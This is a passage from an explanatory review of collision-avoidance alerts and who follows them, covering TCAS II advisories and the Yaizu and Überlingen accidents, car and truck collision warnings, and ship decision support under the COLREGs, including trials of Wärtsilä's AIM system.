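Multiplying this by the frequency of the events gives 5.4 collisions per billion flight hours, or one every 15 years in Europe. The tolerable rate for catastrophic events caused by equipment is one per billion hours. The calculation is rough. If the distances were spread evenly between zero and twice their average, the result would be about 1.3 per billion, which is still above the tolerable rate. Crews also may not have reported every event.

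Nineteen pilots from seven airlines then flew between Paris and Frankfurt in an A320 simulator, with up to seven RAs per flight. They began responding to "Level off" after 2.2 seconds on average, about as fast as to "Climb" or "Descend". They began responding to most "Adjust" RAs after about 3 seconds, and to the one limiting a climb to 2,000 feet per minute after 4.5 seconds. One native English speaker, descending at 1,000 feet per minute, responded to an "Adjust" RA by increasing the descent rate to about 1,600 feet per minute before the other pilot intervened. Eighteen of the 19 pilots preferred "Level off", and the other had no preference.

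All the pilots knew that they would receive a new kind of RA, so their reaction times were probably shorter than in ordinary flight. The comparison between instructions is more informative than the times themselves. The precise limits also had little practical value in the trial, because no pilot flew exactly at the limit. Pilots tended to come closer to level flight than the RA required.

The new instruction had to work in the collision avoidance logic as well as in the cockpit. In a simulation of European operations, it lowered the risk ratio only slightly, from 20.8% to 20.5%, compared with a version that already had improved reversals. But the simulated pilots never responded the wrong way, so this result leaves out the main expected benefit, fewer wrong responses. The average departure from the planned path fell from 280 to 236 feet, and encounters with more than one RA fell by a third.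 The new instruction did slightly worse when an aircraft had threats above and below at the same time, a rare situation in which small adjustments can help.

Chludzinski (2009), in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1*, examined about 8.4 million simulated encounters designed to push TCAS II to its limits. The change to "Level off" prevented 60 NMACs and caused 17. When a crew ignores an instruction to level off, TCAS II can detect this sooner than when a crew ignores a milder limit on vertical speed, so it can reverse the other aircraft's RA earlier. In some of the 17 failures, the change caused an NMAC by shifting a later RA by one second. These counts favour the change but do not measure its effect in normal traffic, where such encounters are rare.

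### Did wrong-way responses become rarer?

Radar studies from before and after the change allow only a weak comparison. In the 2009 data, 0.3% to 0.4% of responses to "Adjust" RAs were wrong-way. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, found one wrong-way response among 759 "Level off" RAs in European airspace, or 0.13%. If the true rate had stayed at 0.35%, a sample of that size would contain at most one wrong-way response about a quarter of the time. The two studies also defined a wrong-way response differently.

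Airlines' own flight data had shown a much higher earlier rate, nearly 5% of "Adjust" RAs. Comparing that figure with the later study's one case in 759 may overstate the improvement, because the later study's radar data were updated only every four seconds and could miss brief wrong movements that onboard recordings can capture.

The definition of an opposite response can greatly change the result. Michalski and Drozdowski's other scoring method classed 41% to 43% of responses to "Level off" as opposite after eight seconds. That method does not account for the aircraft's vertical speed when the RA began. A pilot climbing at 3,000 feet per minute who waits the standard five seconds and then levels off at a quarter of g is still climbing at about 1,550 feet per minute after eight seconds. The method that found one case checks whether the vertical speed changed in the wrong direction, which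 is closer to the original problem.

Wrong-way responses still happen. EUROCONTROL's *Level Off RA not followed* (2022) describes a crew that responded to "Level off" by descending faster, reaching 2,700 feet per minute. The aircraft passed 1,035 feet apart vertically; a correct response would have given 1,293 feet. The crew learned of its mistake only from the investigation. The display should have shown the vertical speed in the red range, but that was evidently not enough for the crew to notice the mistake.

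### When the advice changes

"Level off", which is used to stop a crew from approaching another aircraft, can also weaken an earlier RA, such as "Climb, climb". Michalski and Drozdowski examined 138 such changes and found that 63 of the crews (46%) were still exceeding the required vertical speed eight seconds later. They suggest that pilots may hesitate to give up a manoeuvre that is increasing the distance from the threat.

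Another RA, "Maintain vertical speed, crossing, maintain", includes a word that requires no action. "Crossing" means only that the aircraft is about to pass through the other's altitude, but a crew could easily take it as a warning to do something different. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, therefore advises crews always to check the RA display and follow it. That advice is sound if the display is clear, but with "Adjust vertical speed" the display was the main source of the error.

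### Sound, light and touch in road vehicles

The wording of a car's collision warning matters less than how quickly the warning gets the driver to look at the road. In *A Test Track Protocol for Assessing Forward Collision Warning Driver-Vehicle Interface Effectiveness*, Forkenbrock, Snyder and colleagues (2011) tested this for NHTSA with 64 drivers from Ohio. Each driver followed another car around a test track while doing tasks that briefly took their eyes off the road. During the last task, the car ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary, full-size balloon car. Each driver received one of eight alerts 2.1 seconds before they would have hit it.

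Alerts that tightened the seat belt worked best, but 17 of the 32 drivers who received one (53.1%) still hit the balloon car. The short time available helps explain this. A car at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour) covers 31.5 metres in 2.1 seconds. Braking to a stop at 6 metres per second squared takes about 19 metres, which leaves the driver 0.85 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake. Some drivers could avoid the collision by steering instead.

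The type of alert significantly affected how soon drivers looked up and how much speed they lost. Once they were looking ahead, it did not significantly affect how quickly they released the accelerator, or how quickly or how hard they braked or steered. The belt's advantage therefore seems to come from redirecting attention. A belt alert does not depend on where the driver is looking or how noisy the car is. The same is true of a vibrating seat, but drivers might notice or interpret it differently, so the belt result does not show that vibration would work as well.

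A visual warning on the dashboard can draw the driver's eyes away from the road. *Evaluation of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Warning Interfaces* (Tidwell, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) measured how quickly truck and motorcoach drivers in experiments looked at the road, released the accelerator and braked. Drivers responded significantly faster with a warning than without one. The researchers concluded that sound should be the main alert and that a dashboard display should only add information, so that drivers look at the road first. Muting the radio and other sounds in the cab brought no benefit if the warning was 15 decibels louder than the background noise. The study did not test alerts that drivers feel.

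A loud warning also annoys people when it is unnecessary, so designers have a reason to try softer ones. A carmaker faced this problem, which led to three simulator studies in 2008, 2014 and 2023. In each, groups of 16 people drove along a rural highway at night for 15 minutes and then met a sudden hazard while distracted by reading numbers aloud or silently. The 2023 study compared the standard chime with a softer one and one that faded, and found no significant difference in response times. With only 16 drivers per group, it could easily have missed a small delay.

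The median response to the standard chime was also about a quarter of a second slower in 2023 than in 2008, so a car at 20 metres per second would travel 5 metres further before the driver responded. In 2008, a few drivers without a warning reacted before finishing the distraction task, but none did in 2023. Drivers may have become more complacent or more easily distracted, but the studies used different people, so the trend is only suggestive. The fading chime in 2023 did produce significantly different response times from the standard chime in 2008, but that comparison mixes the effect of the chime with whatever else changed in 15 years.

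If an alert helps mainly by making drivers look up, a car with a camera facing the driver could match the alert to where the driver is looking. It could tighten the seat belt of someone looking at a phone and sound a quieter tone for someone already watching the road. A distracted driver whom the camera mistook for attentive would still hear a tone, so the mistake would do less harm than if the system gave attentive drivers no alert. None of these road experiments tested such a system.

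### A checklist for judging an alert

Designers should test an alert on people who do not know when it will come, and check five things:

- **Direction:** Users should move the right way when they have only the sound, and again when they have only the display. Testing both together can hide a fault in one of them.
- **Required action:** Users should know what to do and when to stop doing it. If the alert prescribes no action, one look at the situation should make the choice clear.
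- **Urgency:** Users should respond faster to a command than to a caution, and should not mistake one for the other.
- **Distinctness:** Users should recognise the alert over realistic noise and among the vehicle's other alarms.
- **Changes:** Users should notice when the advice strengthens, weakens or reverses, and respond within the time the designers assumed.

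## Deciding whose instruction the crew follows

A pilot who understands a resolution advisory (RA) may still hesitate to follow it if the controller has just ordered the opposite. The RA appears only in the cockpit, so until a crew reports it, a controller who sees two aircraft converging will try to separate them and may tell one to descend just as TCAS II advises it to climb. This happened over Japan in January 2001 and over southern Germany in July 2002. Each time, one crew followed its RA and the other followed the controller.

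### Japan, January 2001

On 31 January 2001, Japan Airlines flight 907, a Boeing 747 with 427 people aboard, was climbing out of Tokyo towards 39,000 feet. Flight 958, a DC-10 of the same airline with 250 aboard, was flying level at 37,000 feet. According to Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission, a trainee controller and the supervisor had forgotten about the DC-10. Their radar should have warned them three minutes before the aircraft lost their standard separation. The warning came about two and a half minutes late because the software did not allow for the 747's turn.

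| Seconds before passing | Event |
|---|---|
| 56 | The conflict alert appears on the controllers' radar. The 747 is climbing through 36,700 feet. |
| 52 | Traffic advisories (TAs) sound in both cockpits. |
| 44 | The trainee tells the 747 to descend to 35,000 feet. |
| 36 | The 747 receives a "Climb" RA and the DC-10 a "Descend" RA. The 747's crew is reading back the controller's instruction. |
| 33 | The trainee tells the DC-10 to turn right. Its crew does not reply. |
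| 28 | Both aircraft begin to descend, the 747 from 37,200 feet. |
| 22 | The DC-10's RA strengthens to "Increase descent". |
| 9 | The supervisor tells the 747 to climb to 39,000 feet. Its crew does not respond. |
| 5 | The 747's RA strengthens to "Increase climb" as it descends through 36,200 feet. |
| 0 | The 747 passes just below the DC-10, between 35,500 and 35,700 feet. |

The trainee had meant to tell the DC-10 to descend, which would have agreed with both RAs, but gave the wrong flight number. Neither controller noticed, even when the 747's crew read the instruction back.

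The 747's captain kept descending because he had already cut the engines to idle and started down, could see the other aircraft, and feared a stall if he pulled up with so little thrust. He also assumed that the controller had taken all the traffic into account. *Near collision over Yaizu* (EUROCONTROL, ACAS II Bulletin, 2022) puts the vertical gap at 130 feet, about twice the height of a 747. If the captain had followed the first RA, his aircraft would have been at 37,800 feet when the two passed.

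At the last moment he pushed the nose down so sharply that people and galley carts hit the cabin ceiling. This injured a hundred people, nine of them seriously.

### Überlingen, July 2002

Seventeen months later, a Tupolev Tu-154M was carrying 60 passengers and 9 crew from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet at night near the German town of Überlingen, under Zurich air traffic control. The timeline comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the final report by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau.

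| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TAs sound in both cockpits. The aircraft are 9.9 nautical miles apart. |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts down. At the same moment it receives a "Climb" RA and the Boeing a "Descend" RA. |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot says that TCAS is advising a climb. The instructor, who is in command, replies that the controller is guiding them down. |
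| 30 | The pilot flying the Tupolev pulls back, and the descent stops getting steeper. |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend. |
| 27 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes forward again, and the descent soon exceeds 2,000 feet per minute. |
| 22 | The Boeing's RA strengthens to "Increase descent". |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio. The controller does not take it in. |
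| 8 | The Tupolev's RA strengthens to "Increase climb". The copilot again says that TCAS is advising a climb. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. All 71 people aboard die. |

The controller was working two radar positions alone while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had removed the visual conflict alert from his screen and cut the direct telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict developing two minutes before the collision but could not reach him.

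The Tupolev's crew had poor guidance. One passage in their manual prohibited manoeuvres against an RA, but another passage describing TCAS gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The pilots had passed a TCAS course but had never practised an RA in a simulator, and according to the airline they had never received one in flight. Russia's rules for its own airspace also required a pilot who saw an aircraft on the left at the same altitude to descend, and the Boeing was on the left.

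### The rule and its exceptions

At the time of the Japanese accident, only some countries had a clear rule. British guidance told pilots to follow the RA if it conflicted with a controller's instruction, and the FAA told crews not to manoeuvre against an RA to comply with a controller. ICAO's operating procedures did not address the conflict. They described the system as an aid and preserved the captain's "best judgment and full authority". ICAO's warning about opposite manoeuvres was in guidance attached to an equipment standard, where few pilots would have looked.

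In a report dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision, the Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission asked ICAO to make explicit whether an RA or a controller's instruction takes priority. The BFU made a similar recommendation that October, and ICAO then changed its procedures. *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material*, a summary by the airlines' association IATA based on ICAO's provisions, states that crews "shall" follow the RA even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction to manoeuvre, unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft.

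Crews must also never manoeuvre opposite to the RA, even if they have already begun the manoeuvre. Both the 747 and the Tupolev were starting to descend when the RA to climb sounded, so continuing may not have felt like disobedience. The BFU therefore recommended that the rule also forbid maintaining a climb or descent in the wrong direction.

The US version is worded less strictly and has one more exception. The FAA's *AC 90-120* (2024), the agency's current guidance to operators, says crews are "advised" to comply, and a separate regulation permits them to depart from their clearance for an RA. According to NBAA (2024), a US business aviation association, the guidance offers an acceptable means of using these systems, so it is not a binding rule. The FAA also accepts non-compliance if the crew definitely has the threat in sight and can ensure separation. By contrast, EUROCONTROL's ACAS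 II Bulletin tells pilots to follow the RA even if they believe they can see the other aircraft.

Under both versions, an RA takes priority over a controller's instruction, but the two do not always conflict. TCAS II advises only on vertical movement, so a crew can often turn as the controller asks while climbing or descending as the RA requires. The FAA tells crews to do this when they have to break off certain approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. If the turn makes the required climb rate impossible, they should stop turning.

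In *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, the international pilots' and controllers' federations, IFALPA and IFATCA, advise pilots to reply "Unable, TCAS RA" when a controller's instruction conflicts with an RA. The federations want controllers to answer "Roger" and give no further instructions, but the FAA lets controllers continue to give instructions that do not contradict the RA.

### Who is responsible when a crew does not respond

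According to the FAA, a crew that does not respond to an RA "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation". The same sentence appeared in the agency's 2011 guidance, where, as Rosenkrans quotes it, it followed a warning that crews might hesitate because of their clearance or for fear of later FAA scrutiny. In that context, the sentence was meant to persuade crews to comply, and it fairly describes what they give up if they don't.

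It is less convincing as a statement of who is legally responsible. Under the same guidance, a controller stops being responsible for separation once the crew has reported an RA and begun to manoeuvre in response. If the crew neither reports the RA nor follows it, the controller remains formally responsible without knowing that an RA exists.

The crew also cannot ensure separation alone, because it depends partly on what the other aircraft does. Rosenkrans noted that when one crew fails to respond, the other has to manoeuvre more, and the aircraft may still pass closer together. A crew that refuses an RA therefore imposes a risk on the people in the other aircraft, who have no say in the decision.

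A crew that responds to a resolution advisory (RA) takes on some responsibility, because during the manoeuvre the controller is not responsible for keeping the aircraft clear of third aircraft, terrain or obstacles. The controller becomes responsible again when the aircraft is back at its assigned altitude, or when approved separation exists again and the crew has completed either the RA manoeuvre or an amended clearance.

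### The case for a nearly binding rule

The altitudes at Überlingen are the best argument for the rule. The Boeing and the Tupolev both started at about 36,000 feet and collided at 34,890, so each had descended about 1,100 feet. If either had stayed level, the other would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The controller's instruction to the Tupolev to descend would therefore have worked if the Boeing had not also descended.

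A pilot therefore cannot judge an RA only by whether the manoeuvre looks sensible from the cockpit. Both crews must follow vertical instructions from the same source. TCAS II can be that source because the two units have already coordinated opposite directions. The controller often cannot be, because the other aircraft may be on another frequency or, as at Überlingen, already following an RA. The controller's altitude data may also be older. An aircraft descending at 2,000 feet per minute loses about 270 feet between updates of a radar display that refreshes every eight seconds.

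Nobody in these two accidents had complete information. The Zurich controller told the Tupolev's crew that the traffic was ahead to the right, when it was on the left, and the Tupolev's navigator thought the other aircraft would pass beneath them. In Japan, the 747's captain thought the DC-10 was flying level when it was descending. The Japanese investigators concluded that pilots at that height and speed can barely judge another aircraft's vertical movement by eye until it is very close.

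Crews also have little time for discussion. In both accidents, the closest approach came only about 36 seconds after the first RAs. The Tupolev's crew spent the first few seconds discussing which instruction to follow. The pilot flying had begun to ease the descent when the controller repeated the instruction to descend. If the crew had known beforehand that the RA took priority, the pilot might have gone on to climb.

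Following an unnecessary RA usually means deviating a few hundred feet from the assigned altitude and making a radio call, while flying opposite to a necessary one can cause a collision.

### Whether the pilot is still a supervisor

One objection to a rule that almost never lets pilots refuse is that it leaves them nothing to supervise, because they only convert the computer's output into movement of the controls. The strength of this objection depends on whether the remaining grounds for refusal are real.

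Stall, windshear and terrain warnings are the clearest grounds for not following an RA, since all of them take priority over it. They require little independent judgement because the pilot is mostly obeying one warning instead of another. But the FAA also asks crews to use judgement when no other warning has sounded, such as on an approach over rising ground or a departure that needs a minimum climb to clear obstacles. TCAS II has no terrain map, so it may advise a descent that the pilot knows would be dangerous.

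The Japanese captain's fear of a stall shows how a pilot can misapply a broad safety exception. A pilot who cannot climb is right to refuse a climb RA, but the 747 could have climbed. After the accident, Japan Airlines told its pilots that an aircraft can climb even at high altitude by trading speed for height. The Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission asked regulators to describe any exceptions as concretely as possible. The FAA now specifies that pilots should follow a climb RA at the maximum certified altitude unless climbing would endanger the aircraft.

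Crews would also be justified in not following an alert they had confirmed was false, but they can seldom confirm this in time, as the false RAs near Washington in March 2025 showed. Rosenkrans reported that improper transmissions from ground stations, often during equipment tests, had also produced alerts about aircraft that did not exist.

If an operator knows of such a problem in advance, its crews can switch to TA-only mode. The FAA allows this at airports or during procedures where the operator has identified a significant potential for inappropriate RAs. The decision then comes minutes or days before the encounter, when there is time to think. The serious drawback is that the crew also loses RAs against real aircraft.

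The US exception for traffic in sight is harder to defend, because both crews in the Japanese accident had excellent visibility and could see each other. The exception is more reasonable near airports, where a pilot may have agreed to keep clear of a particular aircraft by eye and TCAS II has no information about that agreement. Even there, the FAA requires the crew to be certain that they are watching the right aircraft and that it poses no collision hazard.

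The case for refusing an RA is strongest when the pilot has information that TCAS II lacks, such as the position of a mountain or the failure of an engine. It is much weaker when the pilot only has a different estimate of something TCAS II measures better, such as the other aircraft's altitude. The objection is therefore largely right about the few seconds after an ordinary coordinated RA, when the pilot's job is to carry it out. But the pilot still has to recognise the exceptions, and a pilot who refuses an RA can stay level instead of manoeuvring against it.

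### Showing RAs to controllers

The crews' radio reports came too late to help in either accident. The DC-10's crew reported its RA ten seconds after the two aircraft had passed each other, following the airline's instruction to report once the manoeuvre was complete. The Boeing's crew over Überlingen reported 23 seconds after its RA. The two pilots spoke at once, which made the first part of the report unintelligible, and another aircraft was calling the controller on a second frequency.

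Both investigations recommended sending RAs automatically to the controller's radar screen. Japan's aviation authority planned to adapt the screens in 2003 and to replace its radar stations over about ten years. According to the FAA, controllers in the United States still do not learn of an RA unless the crew reports it.

The main argument for a display is that a controller who knows about an RA can stop giving instructions that contradict it. The timelines suggest the benefit would have been limited. The Zurich controller first told the Tupolev to descend seven seconds before the RA, so no display could have prevented that instruction. He repeated it seven seconds after the RA, which might not have appeared by then even on a display that updated every eight seconds, the longest interval the BFU recommended for en-route radar. He then turned to another aircraft, so he might have missed a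 symbol that appeared later without a sound.

In Japan, 27 seconds after the 747's RA, the supervisor told its crew to climb. A display could have shown the RA by then, but the instruction already agreed with it, and the crew did not respond. A display might still have prevented two instructions to turn that the DC-10's crew received while busy with its own RA.

A display could also create problems. It would show what TCAS II had advised, which may differ from what the pilot is doing. A controller who saw "Climb" beside a descending aircraft might intervene and add to the confusion. Many RAs require no departure from the clearance, so showing all of them would distract controllers for little benefit. Regulators would also have to decide whether a controller's responsibility ends when the RA appears on the screen or, as now, after the crew has reported it and begun to manoeuvre.

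The case for showing controllers an aircraft's resolution advisories (RAs) is strongest if the display shows only RAs that require a change of path, gives an audible alert, and comes with a rule that the controller must stop issuing vertical instructions to that aircraft. Crews would still need to report RAs by radio, because only they can confirm that they are following the RA.

### Who answered for the two accidents

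Accident investigators look for causes, not blame, so prosecutors and courts took up the question of guilt. In May 2003, Japanese police referred the 747's captain and both controllers to prosecutors on suspicion of professional negligence. They included the captain because he had not followed the RA, according to Mainichi Shimbun's *JAL pilot, 2 controllers face charges over near-miss* (2003).

Prosecutors charged only the controllers. A Tokyo court acquitted them in 2006, but an appeal court convicted them in 2008 and gave them suspended prison sentences. Japan's Supreme Court upheld that ruling in 2010, holding that the captain had not broken the chain of causation by choosing to keep descending, because the mistaken instruction had strongly influenced his decision.

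Responsibility for the Überlingen collision fell mainly on Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that Skyguide accepted that its controller training and safety management had not been working properly. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Three of those convicted received suspended prison sentences and one was fined. The controller never stood trial, because a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision killed him in 2004. In a civil case in 2006, a German court held Germany liable to the Tupolev's operator for Skyguide's actions in German airspace. Germany appealed, and the parties later settled.

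No court convicted a pilot in either case, so the cases give little direct guidance on how a court would treat a pilot who disobeyed an RA today. Such a pilot would probably have a weaker defence than the Japanese captain, because the rule is now explicit. A pilot who obeys an RA is better protected. Even in 2001, Japan's aviation authority stated that leaving a clearance to follow an RA did not violate the country's aviation law.

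Drivers have no equivalent rule, because a forward collision warning creates no general legal duty to brake and ignoring one is not normally an offence in itself. Courts usually ask whether the driver took reasonable care in the circumstances. A warning can count against a driver who ignored it, because it suggests there was time to notice the danger. Its weight should depend on how reliable such warnings are. Nearly all the stationary object alerts in the truck study by Svenson and colleagues were false, so a driver who heard one, looked, saw a clear road and carried on would have behaved reasonably.

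A driver who obeys the warning may also be at fault. If a driver brakes hard for a false alert and is hit from behind, the following driver will often bear most of the blame for driving too close. The first driver may share it, since the warning did not specify a manoeuvre and a look at the road might have shown that braking was unnecessary. Courts in many US states make some allowance for people who react imperfectly to a sudden emergency they did not cause. If the warning system was defective, an injured person may also have a claim against the manufacturer. A driver who hits something when no warning sounded has a weaker excuse, because drivers must watch the road with or without a warning.

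## Advising ships' officers under the collision regulations

The COLREGs set out in detail which vessel should manoeuvre and how. A pilot normally follows a resolution advisory at once, but a ship's officer who receives a recommended course change must first decide whether these rules allow it.

### What the rules require

Rule 5 requires every ship to keep a proper lookout at all times by sight, hearing and all other available means, including radar. The officer of the watch uses this information to judge whether there is a risk of collision. The traditional test is to take repeated compass bearings of the other ship. If the bearing barely changes while the distance shrinks, the ships are probably on a collision course. A radar plotting aid does a similar check continuously and shows the closest point of approach (CPA). Under Rule 7, an officer in doubt must assume that a risk exists, and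 officers should not make assumptions based on scanty information, especially from radar.

The rules then assign duties:

| Situation | Which ship keeps clear | What the other ship does |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking, from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other ship's beam | The overtaking ship | Keeps its course and speed |
| Two power-driven ships meeting head-on | Both, by turning to starboard | The same |
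| Two power-driven ships crossing | The one with the other on its starboard side, which should also avoid crossing ahead | Keeps its course and speed |
| Poor visibility, ships not in sight of each other | Both | Neither has the duty to hold its course |

The give-way vessel must take early and substantial action to keep clear of the stand-on vessel, which holds its course. Under Rule 8, a change of course or speed should be large enough for the other ship to notice readily by eye or on radar, so officers should avoid a series of small changes.

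The stand-on vessel's duty changes as the ships approach each other. At first it must hold its course and speed, so that the give-way vessel's officer can plan around it. It may manoeuvre once it is apparent that the give-way vessel is not acting properly, and it must do so once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone. The rules set no distance or time for any of these stages. They also require good seamanship, and Rule 2 allows officers to depart from the other rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger.

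### A crossing worked through

Suppose a ship is steering north at 15 knots when its officer sees another ship 6 nautical miles away on a bearing of 045 degrees, or north-east. The other ship is steering west, also at 15 knots. Each is 4.24 miles from the point where their tracks cross, so they will collide there in about 17 minutes. After five minutes they will be 4.2 miles apart, and the bearing will still be 045 degrees.

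The northbound ship has the other on its starboard side, so it must give way. If it immediately turns 30 degrees to starboard, the CPA increases from zero to about 1.55 miles, and it passes behind the westbound ship. Because the two speeds are equal, the CPA after a turn of θ degrees at a distance *D* is *D* × sin(θ/2). The table applies this formula to later turns. The formula leaves out the time a ship takes to change its heading, so the real distances would be somewhat smaller.

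| Distance when the northbound ship turns | Time left before the collision | CPA after a 30-degree turn | Turn needed for a CPA of 1.5 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 miles | 17 minutes | 1.55 miles | 29 degrees |
| 4 miles | 11 minutes | 1.04 miles | 44 degrees |
| 3 miles | 8.5 minutes | 0.78 miles | 60 degrees |
| 2 miles | 5.7 minutes | 0.52 miles | 97 degrees |

Slowing down would also work. If the northbound ship could halve its speed at once, the CPA would be 1.9 miles. But a large ship loses speed slowly, and the other officer may take longer to notice a change of speed than a change of heading.

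The result also depends on what the westbound ship does. Suppose its officer grows nervous and turns 30 degrees to port just as the northbound ship turns 30 degrees to starboard. The turns cancel out, and the ships collide after about 12 minutes instead of 17. For this reason, under Rule 17, a stand-on vessel that decides to act in a crossing must not turn to port for a ship on its port side, if circumstances allow. Ships have no equivalent of the data link between two TCAS II units, so avoiding a collision depends on both officers reading the situation the same way.

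### How the software finds a manoeuvre

*Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (Weber, Aylward and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), a decision support system from the marine technology company Wärtsilä. AIM takes the positions, courses and speeds of nearby ships from radar and from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast these data. It assumes the other ships will hold their course and speed, and flags any that would come within a set distance in a set time. The researchers used limits of 0.5 miles and 24 minutes.

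AIM then looks for a change of course or speed that keeps the ship clear of all the others. It takes account of the chart, the planned route, how quickly the ship can turn and stop, and the COLREGs. Wärtsilä did not disclose how the algorithm weighs these. Another setting gives the officer a minimum time before the manoeuvre begins, which was two minutes in the trial. If no manoeuvre achieves the set passing distance, AIM reduces that distance and notifies the officer.

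The screen shows a preferred manoeuvre and some alternatives, and the officer can simulate each one to see where the ships would end up. If the officer clicks to accept a course change while the autopilot is following a planned route, the autopilot makes the turn, so AIM is no longer only advisory at that point. Speed changes normally remain manual.

The officer's settings greatly affect the advice. For example, a longer warning time produces an earlier suggestion with a smaller turn. The trial's settings were close to ordinary practice. Weber and colleagues cite a study of traffic in Norwegian waters in which ships acted on average 18 to 20 minutes before the closest approach and passed about 0.6 miles apart, though with wide variation.

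In the crossing above, these settings would flag the conflict at once, because the ships would meet in 17 minutes. A turn of only about 10 degrees at 6 miles would give a CPA of 0.5 miles. A program that looked for the smallest sufficient turn would choose it, but the officer on the other ship might not notice it. The programmer therefore also has to decide how large a turn must be to be obvious, because Rule 8 does not specify this.

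### Why the rules are hard to compute

Some of the rules set exact boundaries, but mariners may not apply them exactly. AIM calculates whether a ship is overtaking or crossing, and the two carry completely different duties. In one trial encounter near the boundary, several officers judged that a ship was overtaking when AIM treated it as crossing. An officer who thinks the other ship is overtaking expects it to keep clear, but that ship's software may be advising its officer to hold course.

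Expert judges can also disagree about which collision rule applies. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The collision regulations and autonomous shipping* discusses a 2015 collision off Dubai in which duties under the COLREGs appeared to conflict. The Ever Smart was leaving a narrow channel while the Alexandra I waited to enter it. A program on either bridge would have had to decide within minutes whether the crossing rule applied. Two English courts held that it did not, but the UK Supreme Court held in 2021 that it did.

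When three ships meet, the rules may give one of them incompatible duties, to hold its course for one vessel and to keep clear of another. AIM then drops the duty to hold course and deals with the vessel the ship must avoid. This is often sensible, but it makes the ship less predictable to the vessel that expects it to hold its course.

One of the Chalmers scenarios, off the Swedish coast at Halland, shows how reasonable advice to two ships can conflict. A northbound ship, Alpha, was overtaking a slower one, Charlie, with land to starboard. A third ship, Bravo, was approaching head-on from 12 miles away. AIM advised Alpha to turn to port, away from the land and around Charlie. It advised Bravo to turn to starboard, as the rule for head-on meetings requires. Both turns were to the west, so Alpha and Bravo could have ended up in a new crossing situation if both officers had complied.

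The port turn may break the head-on rule, but Weber and colleagues note that at 12 miles the rules may not yet apply, and that keeping away from land can be good seamanship. Most of the officers instead assumed that Bravo's officer would see how little room the other two ships had and turn far enough to starboard to let Alpha overtake on Charlie's port side. That worked in the simulator, but it could also count as a breach of the COLREGs. A designer who copied this approach would make the software depend on another officer's courtesy.

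Researchers do not always try to meet the rules. Weber and colleagues cite a review of artificial intelligence for ship collision avoidance in which only 48% of the studies complied with the COLREGs. Even a compliant algorithm can behave unexpectedly when its settings change. Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom (2023) warned in a follow-up project, *COLREG 2*, that the effects of tuning an algorithm for a particular ship and voyage are basically unknown without testing and a thorough understanding of the algorithm.

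### The Chalmers trial of AIM

In late 2020, Weber and colleagues tested AIM in the bridge simulators of Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. The participants were nineteen Swedish men, including seven final-year students and a few working officers, pilots and instructors. They sailed three scenarios, all in calm weather and good visibility, with three participants at a time each commanding a ship for about 25 minutes. Each participant sailed some scenarios with AIM and some without it.

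Before each run, the participants wrote down which ship they were most concerned about, what they planned to do and what they expected the others to do. The ship they named was also AIM's main target in 44 of 56 cases (79%). Their planned manoeuvre matched AIM's preferred one closely in 17 of 55 cases and moderately in another 23, or 73% in total. In the moderate matches, the officer planned the same kind of manoeuvre but typically later, and therefore with a larger change of course or speed.

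This agreement shows that AIM's advice was usually recognisable to a trained officer. The study compared plans and tracks but did not measure the risk of collision, so it does not show that following the advice is safer. The report is also unclear about whether participants could already see AIM's suggestions when they wrote their plans. If some could, AIM may have influenced the plans it was compared with.

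Officers were worse at predicting each other, and 42 of their 109 predictions about another ship were wrong. These errors seldom caused trouble, as officers kept to their original plan with at most small changes in 51 of 58 cases. They watched what the other ships did and adjusted. In 11 of the 29 cases classified for AIM's influence, the officer had probably followed AIM instead of the original plan.

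Some suggestions confused the participants. Officers of stand-on vessels did not see why AIM suggested any manoeuvre, although its advice was to hold course and speed for at least 15 minutes, then turn if the other ships had still not given way. AIM also listed a full 360-degree turn among its alternatives without labelling it as an emergency manoeuvre, and some officers took it for an ordinary option.

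Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, analysed the group interviews held after the runs. Participants liked AIM and found it easy to use. They especially valued the play-ahead function, and some compared AIM to a "buddy" or a co-pilot. They soon dismissed it if its first suggestions contradicted their own plan, but tolerated later disagreements better if the first suggestions matched. This is a poor way to calibrate trust, because early agreement in an easy situation is weak evidence that the advice will be good in a harder one.

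The participants also said they would use AIM less in heavy traffic, where they preferred to look out of the window and use the radar. They wanted it mainly for planning in quieter waters. If officers generally behave this way, such a system will help least in some of the situations where a collision is most likely.

### Sharing planned routes

Officers predict one another's movements poorly partly because radar shows a ship's current heading but not where it will turn next. Several participants suggested combining AIM with route exchange, in which ships broadcast their planned routes. Aylward, Weber and colleagues had already tested route exchange without AIM in *Are You Planning to Follow Your Route?* (2020). The chart display showed the next seven waypoints of another ship's route and could calculate where the two ships would meet if both kept to their routes and current speeds.

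Twenty-four experienced navigators, half in Gothenburg and half in Southampton, sailed six scenarios with three ships each. They completed 24 runs with route exchange and 24 without. An officer's action counted as a breach if it went against the COLREGs within 3.5 miles and less than 12 minutes before the closest approach, even if the ships had agreed on the manoeuvre by radio.

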